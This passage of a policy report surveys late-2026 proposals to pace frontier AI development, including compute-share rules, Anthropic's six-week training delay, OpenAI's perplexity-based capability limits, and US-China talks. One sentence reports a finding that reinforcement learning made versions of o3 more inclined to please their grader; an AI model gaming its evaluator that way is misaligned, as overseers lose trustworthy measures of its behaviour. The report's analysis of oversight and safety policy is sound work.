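| Temporary pause | Stop improving their best models, for example by using all their computing power for customers | They could prepare training data for later |
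| Shares of computing power | Use at least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Most of the extra time comes while AI is still weak |
| Older models only | Do AI research only with models at least nine months old | Auditors must recognize AI research when they see it |
| Risk limit | Keep the chance of catastrophe below a level such as 1% a month | Assessors must judge the risk well and resist pressure |

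Under the second option, companies would have to publish their safety research because auditors can't easily separate it from work that makes AI more capable. A company that used its safety share for capability research would pay for all of it and give its rivals the results. The US government could lift the restrictions if China came close to overtaking the United States.

IFP doubts that the government should slow AI progress now. It considers "pacing" a vague term and the risks of automated research hard to measure, and it warns that slowing down could delay new medicines and economic growth. It prefers an if-then rule, under which the government would first specify which kinds of automated research were dangerous. If a company began doing one of them, the government would give it incentives to move computers and staff into safety work or into wider use of existing AI. Even then, AI progress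 might be much faster than it is today.

Relying on a threshold has little downside if the danger never appears, but a late warning would be harmful. A threshold can gain time only if someone detects the crossing before the dangerous work is over, and METR thought Anthropic might already have missed one crossing.

### The proposals of November and December 2026

Amodei publicly called for slower development in September, and Altman agreed. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he wanted better security and alignment and denied that any particular incident had caused the delay. He still thought a complete halt was neither possible nor desirable.

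Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new leading model to make later models more capable. Amodei suggested a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for every leading developer, along with independent testing. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar considers this inadequate. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a law that would permanently ban superintelligence.

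Altman and Brockman published their own proposal on the same day. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise those limits as safety methods improve. Before crossing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. To cross the first, it would mainly have to show that it could monitor its model's behavior. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) traces the idea to an essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

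If every developer obeyed such limits, no rival could skip the safety work, and a careful project would no longer need a lead to finish that work. But OpenAI did not specify who would enforce the limits.

The proposal also needs a reliable measure of ability. OpenAI suggests combining other tests with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

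Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first word that actually appeared, p₂ the probability for the second, and so on for n words. If a model gives two words probabilities of 1/4 and 1/16, its perplexity is 8, as if it had been choosing among eight equally likely words each time. Better models have lower perplexity. The result also depends on the text and on how a model divides it up, which Pachocki admits makes laboratories' figures hard to compare. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code.

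Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also warned that a limit on perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. This objection is serious because Højmark and colleagues found that such training made versions of o3 more inclined to please their grader, so a limit could slow improvement in perplexity while adding to the safety work.

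Governments have so far delayed particular products and discussed broad principles. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks in mid-2026 to comply with US export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These measures kept models from customers but did not limit the companies' research.

Britain has proposed an international agreement called the Manchester Compact, which it hopes to achieve during its 2027 presidency of the G20. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced on November 30 that the agreement would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The announced topics do not include a limit on how fast AI is developed.

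The United States and China agreed in September to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, Axios reported. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account of the meeting, China said that AI should always remain under human control, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary said the leaders had also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions, but Voice of America found no written statement that included this. The two governments have announced no limit on training and no inspection system. IFP wants them to use the talks to prepare joint safety guidelines and ways to verify them.

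### Whether a developer will give up its lead

Leading developers have accepted some delay for safety, but mostly for weeks or a few months and on terms they control. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as later saying that this probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But a company can still use a model for research while withholding it from customers. METR found that Anthropic's rate of progress roughly doubled over a period that included those months, so the company may have given up more of its commercial lead than of its lead in ability.

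Delaying the next model's training is closer to what a careful project would have to do. A six-week delay equals about half of a three-month lead over American rivals. If safety research went four times as fast as usual, Anthropic could do almost six months of ordinary work in that time, compared with two years in the earlier example. Its rivals may gain less than six weeks, since Anthropic can continue other research during the delay.

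TechTrenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can check when training starts. It concedes that Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and that a false statement to them would carry legal risks. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's announcement. Some funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons, but there was little sign that investors would punish a short delay.

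Whether a company pauses for longer probably depends on what it expects its rivals to do. OpenAI complains that it makes costly safety decisions without knowing whether others apply similar standards. Altman and Amodei have asked for common rules, which fits Fudenberg and Koh's finding that a leader may slow down if it expects its rival to do the same. Outside inspectors could give a company better reason to expect this. But companies can also use the lack of common rules as an excuse not to slow down.

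Amodei has promised to extend Anthropic's delay if he isn't satisfied with its safety work by January. Extending it while OpenAI or Google was pulling ahead would be much stronger evidence than the first six weeks that a developer will give up its lead.
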